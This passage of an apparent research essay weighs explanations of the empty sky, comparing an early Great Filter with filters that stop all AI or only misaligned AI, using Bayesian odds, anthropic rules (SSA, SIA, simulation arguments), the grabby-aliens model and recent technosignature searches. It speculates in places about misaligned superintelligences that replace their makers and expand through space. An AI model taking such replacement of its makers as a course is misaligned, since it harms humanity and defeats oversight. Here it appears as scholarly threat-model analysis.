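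The post also sets aside the possibility that humanity is first, on the grounds that this is much harder to defend than the claim that humanity is early. But being first requires the fewest assumptions about AI of any explanation, and the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues make it quite easy to defend.

### The simplest rival

In the LessWrong debate about friendly and unfriendly AI, one participant argued that neither a good mind nor an evil one would leave the stars to burn unused, and that "the only simple story is that it is empty of life". The participant allowed that the truth might be complicated, but had not heard a complicated story that sounded right. A commenter on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* similarly argued that when we fail to find intelligent life, we should lower our estimate of how common it is before we invent new "epicycles" such as a Great Filter.

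The hypothesis that hardly any civilizations reach AI is simpler than either AI filter because it is enough by itself to explain the silence. For either AI filter to explain it, many civilizations must have reached AI and something must have stopped their machines.

The rival hypothesis also has better independent support. Sandberg and colleagues complain that people entertain mechanisms that silence every civilization "not out of independent scientific plausibility" but because they would explain the silence. The rival rests instead on our ignorance about the origin of life, which would be just as great if we could see alien civilizations.

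To see how much this matters, suppose that before looking at the sky we give an all-AI filter a 1% chance. Separately, we give a 38% chance to being alone in the observable universe, as Sandberg and colleagues do. If the sky is empty only when we are alone or the filter exists, the silence raises the probability of the filter to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.38) ≈ 2.6%

If the chance of being alone were 5%, the probability of the filter would rise to 17%, and if it were one in a million, the filter would be practically certain. A speculative mechanism can therefore become the best explanation, but only once we have good reason to think civilizations are common. The length of the hypothesis doesn't affect this calculation.

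A comment under *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* argues that theories on which only worlds almost exactly like Earth are inhabited should receive a complexity penalty. The penalty is fair if the theory has to list everything special about Earth. But life could also be rare because one chemical step is extremely slow, which a theory can describe with a single number.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) gives a reason to take very small numbers seriously. If we put an unknown compound into many beakers of water, we should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would be a strange coincidence if small differences between the beakers made it dissolve in about half. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior of this shape, in which the weight on a fraction F is proportional to

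1 / [F(1 − F)]

Let F be the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. The prior density becomes very large as F approaches 0 or 1, so "hardly ever" is as natural an answer as "nearly always", and the contrived answers are in between. One could likewise argue that either nearly every advanced machine can travel between the stars or hardly any can, which makes a physical barrier look less contrived too.

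The rival hypothesis does not need any single step to be very improbable. Another participant in the LessWrong debate imagined forty small filters, each of which lets through half of all candidates. Only about one planet in a trillion would pass them all, so we would probably be alone in the Galaxy. Emptying a universe with 10²² suitable planets would take about 73 such filters. This explanation has far more parts than a single Great Filter, but each is quite ordinary, so counting assumptions makes it look worse than it is. As someone replied, it also predicts microbes on a fair number of planets, which we may be able to check.

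*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* offers a version of the rival hypothesis that does not require life or intelligence to be rare. Ivliev suggests that few species combine intelligence with long-term stability, control over AI and an industry that can extend itself beyond its home planet. This identifies where the filter might be but does not explain its cause. If intelligent species are common, we still need to know why practically none of them achieves the whole combination.

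### Whether simplicity can outweigh the silence

A small difference in prior probability would cancel a likelihood ratio of 1.4 to 1 in favour of the all-AI filter. If we set the rival aside and compare only the two AI filters, they would end up equally probable if the misaligned-only filter started at about 58% and the all-AI filter at 42%. A 60% to 40% prior for the misaligned-only filter would shrink to about 52% to 48%, while a 55% to 45% prior would become about 47% to 53%, in favour of the all-AI filter.

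The silence favours the all-AI filter by slightly less than half a bit. Each extra unit of complexity on Jeffreys's scale halves a hypothesis's prior, which is a difference of one bit. So if the misaligned-only filter were simpler by one unit, that would outweigh the silence. If it were more complex by one unit, the odds in favour of the all-AI filter would rise to about 2.8 to 1.

A difference of this size is very hard to justify. Specifying a random letter of the alphabet takes nearly five bits, about ten times the evidence the silence provides, and nobody can describe either filter precisely enough for a one-letter difference to be meaningful. The all-AI filter is shorter if we describe only the outcome. If we have to include the cause, an impatient AI might take more or less space to describe than whatever makes star travel impossible. We don't know what the physical cause would be, so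 we can't measure the length of its description.

The history of science gives another reason not to rely on small differences in simplicity. Darwin and Wallace explained the distribution of species by natural selection and dispersal, with seeds and animals occasionally crossing oceans on currents or ice. Their rivals proposed lost land bridges and, later, moving continents. Darwin's explanation was simpler, and many of the land bridges never existed, but the continents do move.

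The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a preference for parsimony is reasonable only when facts about the particular subject support it. Here the arithmetic of independent failures is a good reason to prefer one shared cause to thousands of separate ones within each kind of filter. It favours a physical barrier over a universal preference for staying at home, and an enforcer over a long list of faults. To choose between a barrier and an enforcer, or between either of them and an AI that is happy with its reward, we would need to know how likely each cause is to exist, which we can't learn by counting causes.

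## What our own existence adds

The calculations so far have treated an untouched Earth as the same kind of evidence as an empty sky. But a young civilization can arise only where no expanding one has arrived first, so every young civilization finds its own planet untouched, however crowded the universe is elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. One rule leaves the odds between the two AI filters nearly even, while another can raise them to a hundred million to one.

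### Why the survivors see an empty sky

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, treat each expansion as a sphere that grows at a fixed speed v, which they give as a fraction of the speed of light. As before, let S be the number of expansions we should expect to know about by now. The chance that none of them has reached us is

e^(−S × v³)

and the chance that we see none on its way, given that none has arrived, is

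e^(−S × (1 − v³))

If we multiply the two, v cancels and we get the e^(−S) of the earlier calculations. But if we take our existence for granted, only the second factor is evidence, and it is weak because, as before, very fast expansions arrive soon after their light does. If S is 1,000 and the spheres grow at 99.9% of the speed of light, only three of the 1,000 would be visible and not yet here. A civilization that exists would then see an empty sky about 5% of the time.

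This also weakens the case for an all-AI filter over a misaligned-only one. With a thousand superintelligences, of which one in a hundred is aligned, the silence favoured the all-AI filter by 22,000 to 1. The ratio falls to 1.03 to 1 if the ten aligned ones expanded at 99.9% of the speed of light and we count only what a surviving civilization could see.

As before, this does not explain why we live so late, which is a serious problem. Suppose that the universe does not expand, that civilizations and waves of expansion both start at a constant rate, and that a hundred waves should have reached a typical place by now. That number grows with the fourth power of time, because new waves keep starting and old ones keep growing, so only about six should have reached a typical place halfway through the period. Fewer than one in 5,000 of the civilizations that arise on untouched planets would then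 live in the second half of the period, and we would be at the very end of it.

Waves of expansion can fill the universe even if they rarely start. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) uses a model with only three parameters: how often waves start, how fast they travel, and when the first one could have started. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. So if we exist at a typical time for an untouched civilization, expansions must be very rare, but some could still have happened.

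### The grabby aliens model

We would be late in a universe that filled up long ago, but we seem to be early relative to how long stars last. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them in a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

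They explain our early date by a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon occupy all of space, anyone who is going to evolve on an untouched planet has to do so before then. They call such civilizations "grabby" and assume that they

- expand at the same constant speed in every direction
- visibly change the regions they control
- appear more and more often over time, following a power law based on the hard steps, but never inside a region that others control
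- last until another grabby civilization displaces them

The model has three parameters, and the paper estimates each from something we can observe. It uses the timing of events in Earth's history to estimate the power, with a middle value of 6. It uses today's date to estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, assuming that we live at a typical time for one to start. Our date is informative even if our own descendants never expand. The paper estimates the expansion speed from the empty sky. If civilizations expanded slowly, their territories would look larger than the Moon. We see none, so the speed is probably more than half the speed of light.

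By these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, with about one for every million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model does not distinguish aligned AI from misaligned AI, but it can be applied to both filters. It assumes that one civilization in R becomes grabby. If every civilization builds a superintelligence, one in a hundred of these is aligned, and only the aligned ones expand, then R is 100. According to Hanson and colleagues, if quiet civilizations last a million years, R would have to be over 1,000 for us to expect even one whose signals could be reaching us now, and over ten million for us to expect one that is active in our own Galaxy. A filter of this strength that stops only misaligned AI is therefore easily consistent with a universe in which some civilizations become grabby and we hear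 no signals from quiet ones.

A perfect all-AI filter fits our early date less well, because there is no deadline if nobody ever expands. In the model without a deadline, we are among the earliest 1% of civilizations if planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years. If our early date is a real puzzle, it is evidence against a perfect all-AI filter, and could easily outweigh the 1.4 to 1 evidence for it from the silence.

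There are good reasons to doubt that the puzzle is real. It depends on the hard-steps model, which, as Kipping notes, has been strongly criticized. It also depends on small, dim stars being good places for life. If their planets are mostly barren, the time we appeared is unremarkable. Hanson and colleagues object that this would require advanced life to follow a path very like Earth's, but it may well have to.

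*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* finds the model in tension with the principle that our part of the universe is typical, although an empty patch is no great coincidence if half of space is still unoccupied. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts quiet expansion and argues that the model is more informative about how densely expanding civilizations are spread than about what they look like. Quiet expansion would set the same deadline as loud expansion if it kept new civilizations from arising.

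Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with more parameters, including the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and could not reproduce its main result. Using the kind of anthropic reasoning implicit in the original paper, Cook was about 85% confident that we will never meet a grabby civilization. Our early date is surprising only if there are many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets. But our early date is evidence against that combination, so we should give it up before we invoke aliens. One of Cook's toy comparisons involved a universe with about 5,200 grabby civilizations by the age of 20 billion years, which is enough to set a deadline. It fitted our situation ten thousand times worse than a similar universe with practically none.

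Cook also argues that the original paper compares us with two groups. It estimates the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for equally long, and then finds us early by comparing us with civilizations on all planets. Within the first group we are not especially early. Hanson replied that there are other grounds for expecting many hard steps. Cook conceded that the replication's starting assumptions about their number had been naive, but still found the deadline effect weak. Astronomers may be able to establish whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. If they definitely can, Cook's answer changes to favor grabby civilizations.

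### Two rules for reasoning from one's existence

Whom we should compare ourselves with is the central question of anthropic reasoning, which asks what we can infer from the fact that we exist and are who we are. There are two main rules:

- The self-sampling assumption, or SSA, tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some group, known as the reference class.
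- The self-indication assumption, or SIA, tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. A hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it contains who could be you.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one person, in room 1. On tails, it creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. You wake up in one of the rooms and know all this, but not your room number.

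Under SSA, somebody was going to wake up either way, so you learn nothing from waking up and the chance of tails stays at 50%. Under SIA, you could be any of ten people if the coin landed tails but only one if it landed heads, so the chance of tails is 10 in 11.

Now you open the door and see that you are in room 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in ten chance if it landed tails. Under SSA, the chance of heads rises to 10 in 11. Under SIA, the evidence cancels the earlier advantage of tails, and the chance of heads goes back to 50%.

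The second step under SSA has the same form as the doomsday argument. If there will be a vast number of humans in total, it is surprising to be among the first hundred billion or so, so we should expect fewer people to come. SIA blocks that argument, because a longer future also means more people we might have been.

SSA has the extra difficulty that its answer depends on who belongs to the reference class. Suppose that rooms 2 to 10 contain robots instead of people. If robots belong to the reference class, finding that you are the human in room 1 favours heads by ten to one. If they don't, it is no evidence about the coin. Under SIA, it makes no difference whether robots belong, because exactly one observer is in your situation however the coin lands. Carl Shulman sums up the contrast by saying that SSA is about the relative frequency of your experiences and SIA is about their absolute number.

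### SIA doomsday

SIA may block one doomsday argument, but Katja Grace found that it leads to another. In *SIA doomsday* (2010), she compares three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter acts before life begins in the first world, between life and intelligence in the second, and between intelligence and the colonization of space in the third. One planet in each world gets through. The first two worlds therefore each contain one civilization at our stage, while the third contains three.

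If the three worlds start out equally likely, their probabilities under SIA are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The chance that the filter lies ahead of us rises from 1/3 to 3/5, and with billions of planets instead of three it would be close to certain. Hanson had relied on SIA to escape the ordinary doomsday argument. In *Very Bad News*, he wrote that he was drastically raising his estimate of existential risk and was now much more in favor of better refuges.

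Stuart Armstrong at first accepted the argument but changed his mind in *SIA won't doom you*. SIA favours worlds with many civilizations like ours, and some of those worlds have early filters and very many planets. In one of Armstrong's examples, SIA raises the chance of an early filter from 10% to 12%. Grace answered that this works only because the worlds differ in size, and that among worlds of the same size, SIA favours the late filter. Armstrong still expected the effect to be minor once someone had worked through a reasonable range of priors.

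Another objection is that we know we live on Earth, so civilizations on other planets can't be us and shouldn't count. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* made this objection, which was later withdrawn. If an early filter leaves life on one planet in four and a late filter leaves it on all four, Earth has a one in four chance of being inhabited under the early filter and is certain to be inhabited under the late one. Our existence is therefore evidence for the late filter, even though nobody elsewhere could be us.

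Olson and Ord carried out the kind of calculation that Armstrong had asked for, and the effect was not minor. Let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. If we treat every order of magnitude as equally likely for the rate at which such civilizations appear, over a wide enough range, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q itself:

P(q) → P(q) / q

Someone who started out giving equal odds to a 50% chance and a 0.5% chance should now favour the lower one by a hundred to one. If q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to use it, SIA favours lower values of each in the same way. We therefore can't avoid pessimism about survival by supposing that everyone survives but prefers to stay at home.

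*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace 2010), an honours thesis, finds that SIA and a third principle reliably raise the estimated risk to humanity, while SSA raises it in most cases but not all. SSA usually raises it because a late filter stops civilizations from expanding to huge populations, so people at our stage make up a larger share of everyone who ever lives.

### What this implies about an AI explosion

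Later in 2010, Grace extended the argument to AI. As explained earlier, an AI explosion in our future would imply that we are roughly the first civilization in our part of the universe to get this far. If no such explosion is coming, there could be very many civilizations like ours. SIA therefore counts against an AI explosion, by a factor as large as the extra early filter the explosion would require.

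This applies equally to loyal and rogue AIs. Grace concluded that we are less likely than we thought to colonize space, whether peacefully or horribly. The argument gives no reason to worry less about an AI that kills everyone but doesn't colonize space.

SSA's implications depend on whether the reference class of observers includes AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that 10¹¹ humans have lived so far and that an AI explosion would create 10²⁰ artificial minds. If the reference class includes those minds, the chance of being a human rather than one of them is about one in a billion, so under SSA our being human is strong evidence against the explosion.

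If the AI's minds don't belong to our reference class, SSA can favour the explosion instead. Suppose 10¹³ humans would ever live without the explosion, but only 10¹¹ with it. Our chance of being among the first 10¹¹ is then one in a hundred without the explosion and certain with it, so SSA favours the explosion by a hundred to one. This is the ordinary doomsday argument with AI as the cause of doom. It works only for an AI that replaces its makers. An aligned AI that helped 10²⁰ humans to settle the Galaxy would be as improbable under SSA as one that filled it with minds of its own, if those minds did belong to the class.

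There is no agreed way to decide whether a machine belongs in the reference class, and it seems odd that our chances of surviving AI should depend on that decision. SIA has an advantage here because its conclusions don't depend on the choice of reference class.

### SIA and the two AI filters

The earlier calculation treated every order of magnitude of K as equally likely, from 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁰, where K is the expected number of civilizations within view that build a superintelligence. Under SIA, we also have to weight each world by the number of civilizations in it that see an empty sky. (To keep things simple, assume that every civilization at our stage goes on to build a superintelligence.) Let c be the chance that a civilization's AI expands visibly. The weight of a world is then

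K × e^(−cK)

Adding this up over the whole range of K gives a simple result. Apart from a constant that is the same for every hypothesis, the total is

(1 − e^(−c × 10¹⁰)) / c

which is practically 1/c unless c is so small that the upper end of the range gets in the way. As c goes to zero, the total approaches the upper limit itself. With one superintelligence in a hundred aligned, as before, the totals are

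- 1 with no filter on AI, since c is 1
- 100 with a perfect misaligned-only filter, since c is 0.01
- 10¹⁰ with a perfect all-AI filter, since c is 0

So SIA favours the all-AI filter over the misaligned-only filter by a hundred million to one, compared with 1.4 to 1 without SIA. Even someone who initially thought the all-AI filter a million times less plausible would end up favouring it by a hundred to one.

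The misaligned-only filter also explains more of the silence under SIA than it did before. Worlds with less than one civilization now supply only about 1% of the weight, whereas they previously supplied about 92% of the probability of silence. The typical world has roughly a hundred civilizations within view, all of which built misaligned AIs. This makes the inference that aligned AI is rare much stronger. Under a perfect misaligned-only filter, SIA favours by 50 to 1 a world where one superintelligence in a hundred is aligned over a world where half are, while the silence alone barely favoured it.

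However, the factor of 10⁸ depends on the all-AI filter being perfect. The table shows what happens if a small share of AIs get through.

| Share of AIs that get through the all-AI filter | Ratio in favour of the all-AI filter if one AI in 100 is aligned | Ratio if one AI in a million is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁸ to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
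| 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 |

With SIA, the evidence still favours the filter that lets fewer AIs through. Each tenfold difference in how many get through now changes the odds by a factor of ten, rather than by a few per cent as before. We have no idea how many AIs either filter would let through, so SIA makes the advantage much larger but leaves it uncertain.

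The range chosen for K also matters. Without SIA, the lower limit mattered most, but under SIA the upper limit does, because nearly lifeless worlds have almost no weight. If K can be at most a million, a perfect all-AI filter is favored by 10,000 to 1. If K can reach 10¹⁶, the odds are 10¹⁴ to 1, and with no upper limit they are infinite.

It is hard to say what the limit on K should be. In most models, the silent sky sets one. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* finds that SIA favors civilizations being about as common as they can be without making our empty sky too unlikely. But if no AI ever expands, an empty sky is no evidence against a crowded universe, apart from the weak limits from radio searches, and only the number of suitable planets would limit K.

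SIA also doesn't single out AI. If war ended every civilization shortly before it built a superintelligence, just as many people would see an empty sky as under a perfect all-AI filter, and SIA would favour the war explanation just as strongly. SIA counts against an early filter, the explanation that came out best in the earlier sections, so anyone who accepts SIA can take little comfort in the idea that the improbable step is behind us.

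### Reasons to reject SIA

The standard objection to SIA is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two theories, which the evidence supports equally well. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Most people think the philosopher is wrong. The argument for the all-AI filter has the same form, since its factor of 10⁸ comes from the greater number of people that hypothesis implies.

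Infinity makes the problem worse. As Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, if we give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA implies we should be certain that we live in one. One reader thought we should be more careful with infinity rather than abandon SIA. That is fair in general, but it doesn't tell us where to cut off K.

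Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that keeps part of SIA and removes its preference for large populations. Imagine a reasoner called Alice, defined by everything she remembers. If there are N people, each with a tiny chance ε of being exactly Alice, the chance that she exists is about N × ε. The chance that a random pick from the N people is Alice, given that she exists, is 1/N. The product is

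(N × ε) × (1/N) = ε

and N has disappeared. What remains is evidence about proportions. If Alice knows only that she was born in Wales and not in the United States, she should raise her estimate of the Welsh share of the two populations, but she has learned nothing directly about their total. If we apply this to the filters, what counts is the share of civilizations that see an empty sky, not their number. The factor of 10⁸ goes away, and we are left with something close to the modest ratios of the earlier calculation.

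Like SSA, this rule needs a reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not affect any substantive conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question, but their argument is only intuitive, and they leave the formal theory to later work.

SIA does at least make testable predictions. In Olson and Ord's model, it favours slow expansion as well as rare expansion, because slow waves leave more room for civilizations like ours. Under SIA, someone undecided between top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% sure of the lower one. If engineers find that much faster probes are practical, that would count against SIA or the model, and the inflated estimate of our risk would lose its support.

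### Perhaps SIA implies that we are simulated

In *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu and Shulman (2021) reply by applying SIA to simulated people too. A civilization that has spread through space could run enormous numbers of simulations of people like us. If those people are conscious and their experiences match ours, they count as observers under SIA. A late filter leaves many young civilizations but none that could run simulations on that scale. In Xu and Shulman's illustration, an expanding civilization produces a trillion times as many observers in our apparent situation as a region full of civilizations that never leave home, so SIA gives the expansion scenario a trillion times as much weight.

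In the calculation above, a perfect all-AI filter had an advantage of up to 10¹⁰ civilizations. To outweigh that advantage, the expanding AIs within view would need to simulate more than 10¹⁰ civilizations like ours, which is probably a small task for an AI with the energy of many stars. Even a misaligned AI might simulate young civilizations, to learn what kinds of rivals it is likely to meet.

On this view, SIA implies that we are probably in a simulation, and it no longer gives us strong reason to believe in a late filter in the universe outside it. The empty sky would be part of the simulation, so it might be very weak evidence about what real AIs do.

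Critics say this reply changes less than it seems to. Simulating an early civilization takes much less computation than simulating one that fills a galaxy, so if we are simulated, our simulation will probably stop before we reach the stars. If we assume that we are not simulated, we no longer count simulated people, and the original argument applies in full. We might have good reason to act on that assumption, because our choices matter far more if it is true. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA. They argue only that someone who trusts it enough to accept Grace's conclusion has no good reason to stop there.

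They would rather deal with such problems through anthropic decision theory, Armstrong's method for deciding what to do rather than what to believe. To apply a rough version to the two filters, suppose that you care about how much of space your choices could affect, and that everyone in your situation will choose as you do. You would then multiply the number of civilizations that see an empty sky by the chance that each will expand. With no filter on AI, the result is 1 × 1 = 1. With a misaligned-only filter, it is 100 × 0.01, also 1. With an all-AI filter that lets one AI in a million through, it is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, again 1. The extra weight SIA gives to filters that let fewer AIs through cancels exactly, because in worlds with more people like us, each has proportionally less chance of affecting anything beyond home. If the all-AI filter is perfect, the result is 0, and someone with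 these aims can ignore that possibility, however probable it is.

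## Which observations could tell the two filters apart

The evidence for a silent sky is only as strong as the searches behind it. Astronomers have checked many galaxies for very large-scale industry, a small share of nearby stars for smaller-scale activity, and very little of the Solar System for old probes. Nobody designed these searches to tell aligned AI from misaligned AI, and most of what they could find would not do so.

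### Searches for captured starlight

An industry that ran on starlight would have to release the energy as heat. A galaxy full of energy collectors should therefore look dimmer than normal in visible light and brighter than normal in the infrared. Astronomers call the collectors around a single star a Dyson sphere, even if they are a swarm of satellites.

A 2015 survey with the WISE infrared telescope searched about 100,000 objects for this waste heat. It could exclude only inhabitants who captured more than roughly 50 to 80% of their galaxy's light, because ordinary dust also glows in the infrared. The fifth paper in the same series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (August 2026), uses a more sensitive method, which models each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together and checks for leftover heat. The team tested the method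 by adding artificial waste heat to the data for 129 nearby galaxies. It could detect inhabitants who used only 4 or 5% of the starlight in old, quiet galaxies, but only those who used at least 20% in dusty spirals like ours. None of the real galaxies showed signs of a swarm. The team concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have inhabitants who capture a quarter of the light.

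Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, cover far more galaxies with a cruder method. They treat all the infrared light from a galaxy as possible waste heat to set an upper limit for each of 19,617 galaxies. At 95% confidence, at most about one in 6,200 galaxies turns starlight equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's output into heat at around room temperature. This limit uses the rule that if a search of n objects finds nothing, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Here n is slightly below 19,617 because the data for some galaxies could not rule out that much heat. The researchers excluded galaxies with a lot of bright dust or an active black hole, which could have excluded an inhabited one, but the limits were nearly the same without this step.

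These limits are far weaker than the one in 10²² that the Great Filter argument uses. If, for illustration, each galaxy had ten billion suitable planets, the 19,617 galaxies would have about 2 × 10¹⁴, and the survey would show only that fewer than about one in 10¹⁴ has led to industry on that scale. The rest of the argument relies on galaxies that nobody has examined as closely, and on the fact that Earth is untouched.

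The surveys would also miss anything small or very cold. According to the Ĝ team, an astronomer using the newest method from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, would confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years of us. Lacki searched about three million galaxies for very cold industry, but that search applies only to completely enclosed galaxies.

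Searches of individual stars can detect smaller projects but easily produce false positives. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala, searched about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) and in 2024 reported seven candidates, all small red stars with too much infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a distant dusty galaxy almost directly behind each star, which WISE had blurred together with the star. If one star in 80,000 has a bright infrared galaxy that close to it on the sky, a sample of five million contains about sixty such chance alignments. Most of these would fail other checks, but only a few need to pass to produce a list of candidates.

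The other five may have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), by Zackrisson and colleagues, reports that the infrared light is not centred on the star for most of the seven. In another paper from the project, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found nothing unusual about the stars themselves and still had no clear explanation for the extra infrared light. Even a perfect search of five million stars would cover only about one in 20,000 of the stars in our Galaxy.

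### Radio searches

A radio search could find an AI that builds nothing visible, but only if the AI transmits. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot 2026) covers 70,857 stars and about 100 million candidate signals, all of which turned out to be human-made. At 95% confidence, fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light-years has a transmitter that the search could have detected. Such a transmitter would have to be about 2,300 times as powerful as the old planetary radar at Arecibo, always on, and always pointing at us. If it pointed at us only 1% of the time, the limit would weaken to about one star in 160.

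The share of signals a search detects also depends on its software. Margot added artificial signals to the data and found that the UCLA software recovered 94% of them. A simulation of another widely used method recovered only 6 to 25% of signals whose frequency drifted quickly, as would happen with a transmitter on a fast-moving planet.

*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) gets a tighter limit from older data by counting all the stars that happened to be in the telescope's view. It models about 6.2 million stars in 1,229 pointings and finds that at most about one in 100,000 stars within 8,000 light-years has a transmitter of similar power. The limit applies only to signals with almost no drift.

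All these searches look for narrow tones. A civilization might instead spread its signals over a wide band, as we increasingly do. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* covers that case, but its typical limit for a single star is about a million times Earth's radio leakage and about a thousand times what Garrett estimates for a civilization using all the energy its planet receives. For whole galaxies, *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most about one moderately large galaxy in a million gives off artificial radio waves on the scale of a galaxy's entire power.

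### Probes in the Solar System

Searches for probes are the most relevant to quiet expansion and the least complete. In the early 1980s, astronomers used optical telescopes to look for alien probes near Earth and found none. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes such searches as the least explored approach in the field, partly because a thorough search usually needs space missions.

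We may not know what to look for. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that mining on an asteroid by self-copying probes would be hard to tell from natural processes. The Moon looks more promising, because a probe could have set up a factory there and powered it with a nuclear reactor, which would leave unusual ratios of elements such as thorium and barium in the soil. Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift for us as payment for the materials it used, though this suggestion is no reason to expect one.

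*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* points out that to test for quiet expansion, we would have to survey places where a small object could last for a very long time, such as the lunar surface, stable orbits and asteroids. Until somebody does this, we can be much more confident that no AI has taken the Solar System apart than that none has ever visited.

### What signs of life would add

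No one has confirmed a sign of life on Mars or on any planet around another star. The Martian rock known as Cheyava Falls contains iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth, but chemical reactions without life can produce them too. The most publicized claim about a planet outside the Solar System came in April 2025, when a team led by the Cambridge astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas in the atmosphere of K2-18b, 124 light-years away. On Earth, these gases come mostly from marine life. Other astronomers reanalysed the same data and found the evidence too weak to establish that either gas was there. Dimethyl sulfide also occurs in comets, so even a firm detection would not prove that K2-18b has life.

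Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, ask how many planets a telescope would have to examine to learn something from finding nothing. If a fraction η of suitable planets has detectable life, the number needed to find at least one with confidence c is

N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η)

If a telescope studied about 60 planets and found no life, we could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of such planets have life we could detect. The largest telescope under discussion at the time could have studied that many. NASA's current plan, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, aims for about 25 planets, and finding no life on any of them would put the limit at about 11%.

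Technology is harder to constrain because we have to find planets with life first. If 5% of the 60 planets had life, we would have about three to check. Finding no technology on those three would show only that fewer than 64% of planets with life have it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that we would need about 50 planets if life and technology are both common, 100 if life is common but technology is rare, and 3,000 if both are rare.

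They propose that if life turned out to be common and technology rare, the filter would probably be close to us, either in our recent evolutionary past or in our future. But technology might be rare simply because it doesn't last as long as microbes. Suppose every living planet eventually has a visible civilization, which lasts a million of the planet's five billion inhabited years. Only one living planet in 5,000 would show technology at any given time, and a survey of 60 would almost certainly find none.

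Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, also recommend combining the two searches. The closer a late filter is to our present stage, the more planets with life there should be for every planet with technology. If technology were about as common as life, they would take that as evidence that the filter is behind us.

A Galaxy full of long-lived technological civilizations would be good news about survival, but it would not show that the Great Filter is behind us, because Hanson's path ends with visible expansion. If none of those civilizations had spread, something would have to be stopping them at that last step. Haqq-Misra and colleagues discuss a Galaxy where life is rare but most planets with life have technology, and suggest that interstellar travel might then be impossible. If many of the civilizations that stayed home had built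 superintelligence, they would be some of the best evidence we could get for an all-AI filter.

### What each filter leads us to expect

The table assumes, for each filter in turn, that it is the main reason for the silence. A "very surprising" observation is still possible, since one other civilization could get past even an early filter by luck.

| What we might find | Early filter | All-AI filter | Misaligned-only filter |
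|---|---|---|---|
| Simple life is common | Possible if a later step, such as complex cells, is the hard one | Expected | Expected |
| Simple life is absent | Expected if life rarely starts | Surprising | Surprising |
| Dead technological civilizations without machines | Very surprising | Expected if makers and machines die together, or if nobody can build a superintelligence | Expected if misaligned AIs destroy themselves |
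| Machines confined to one system | Very surprising | Expected if AIs can't travel or choose not to | Expected, but nearly all should be misaligned |
| Expanding machines whose makers survive | Very surprising | Should almost never happen | Allowed, but there can't be many |
| Expanding machines whose makers are gone | Very surprising | Should almost never happen | Should almost never happen |

The two rows about simple life help us decide between an early filter and a late one, but they don't directly distinguish the two AI filters, because we would expect the same findings under both. If simple life were common, and we also had reason to think that intelligence often follows, we would have to raise the lowest plausible number of civilizations that reach AI. The silence would then favour the all-AI filter more strongly.

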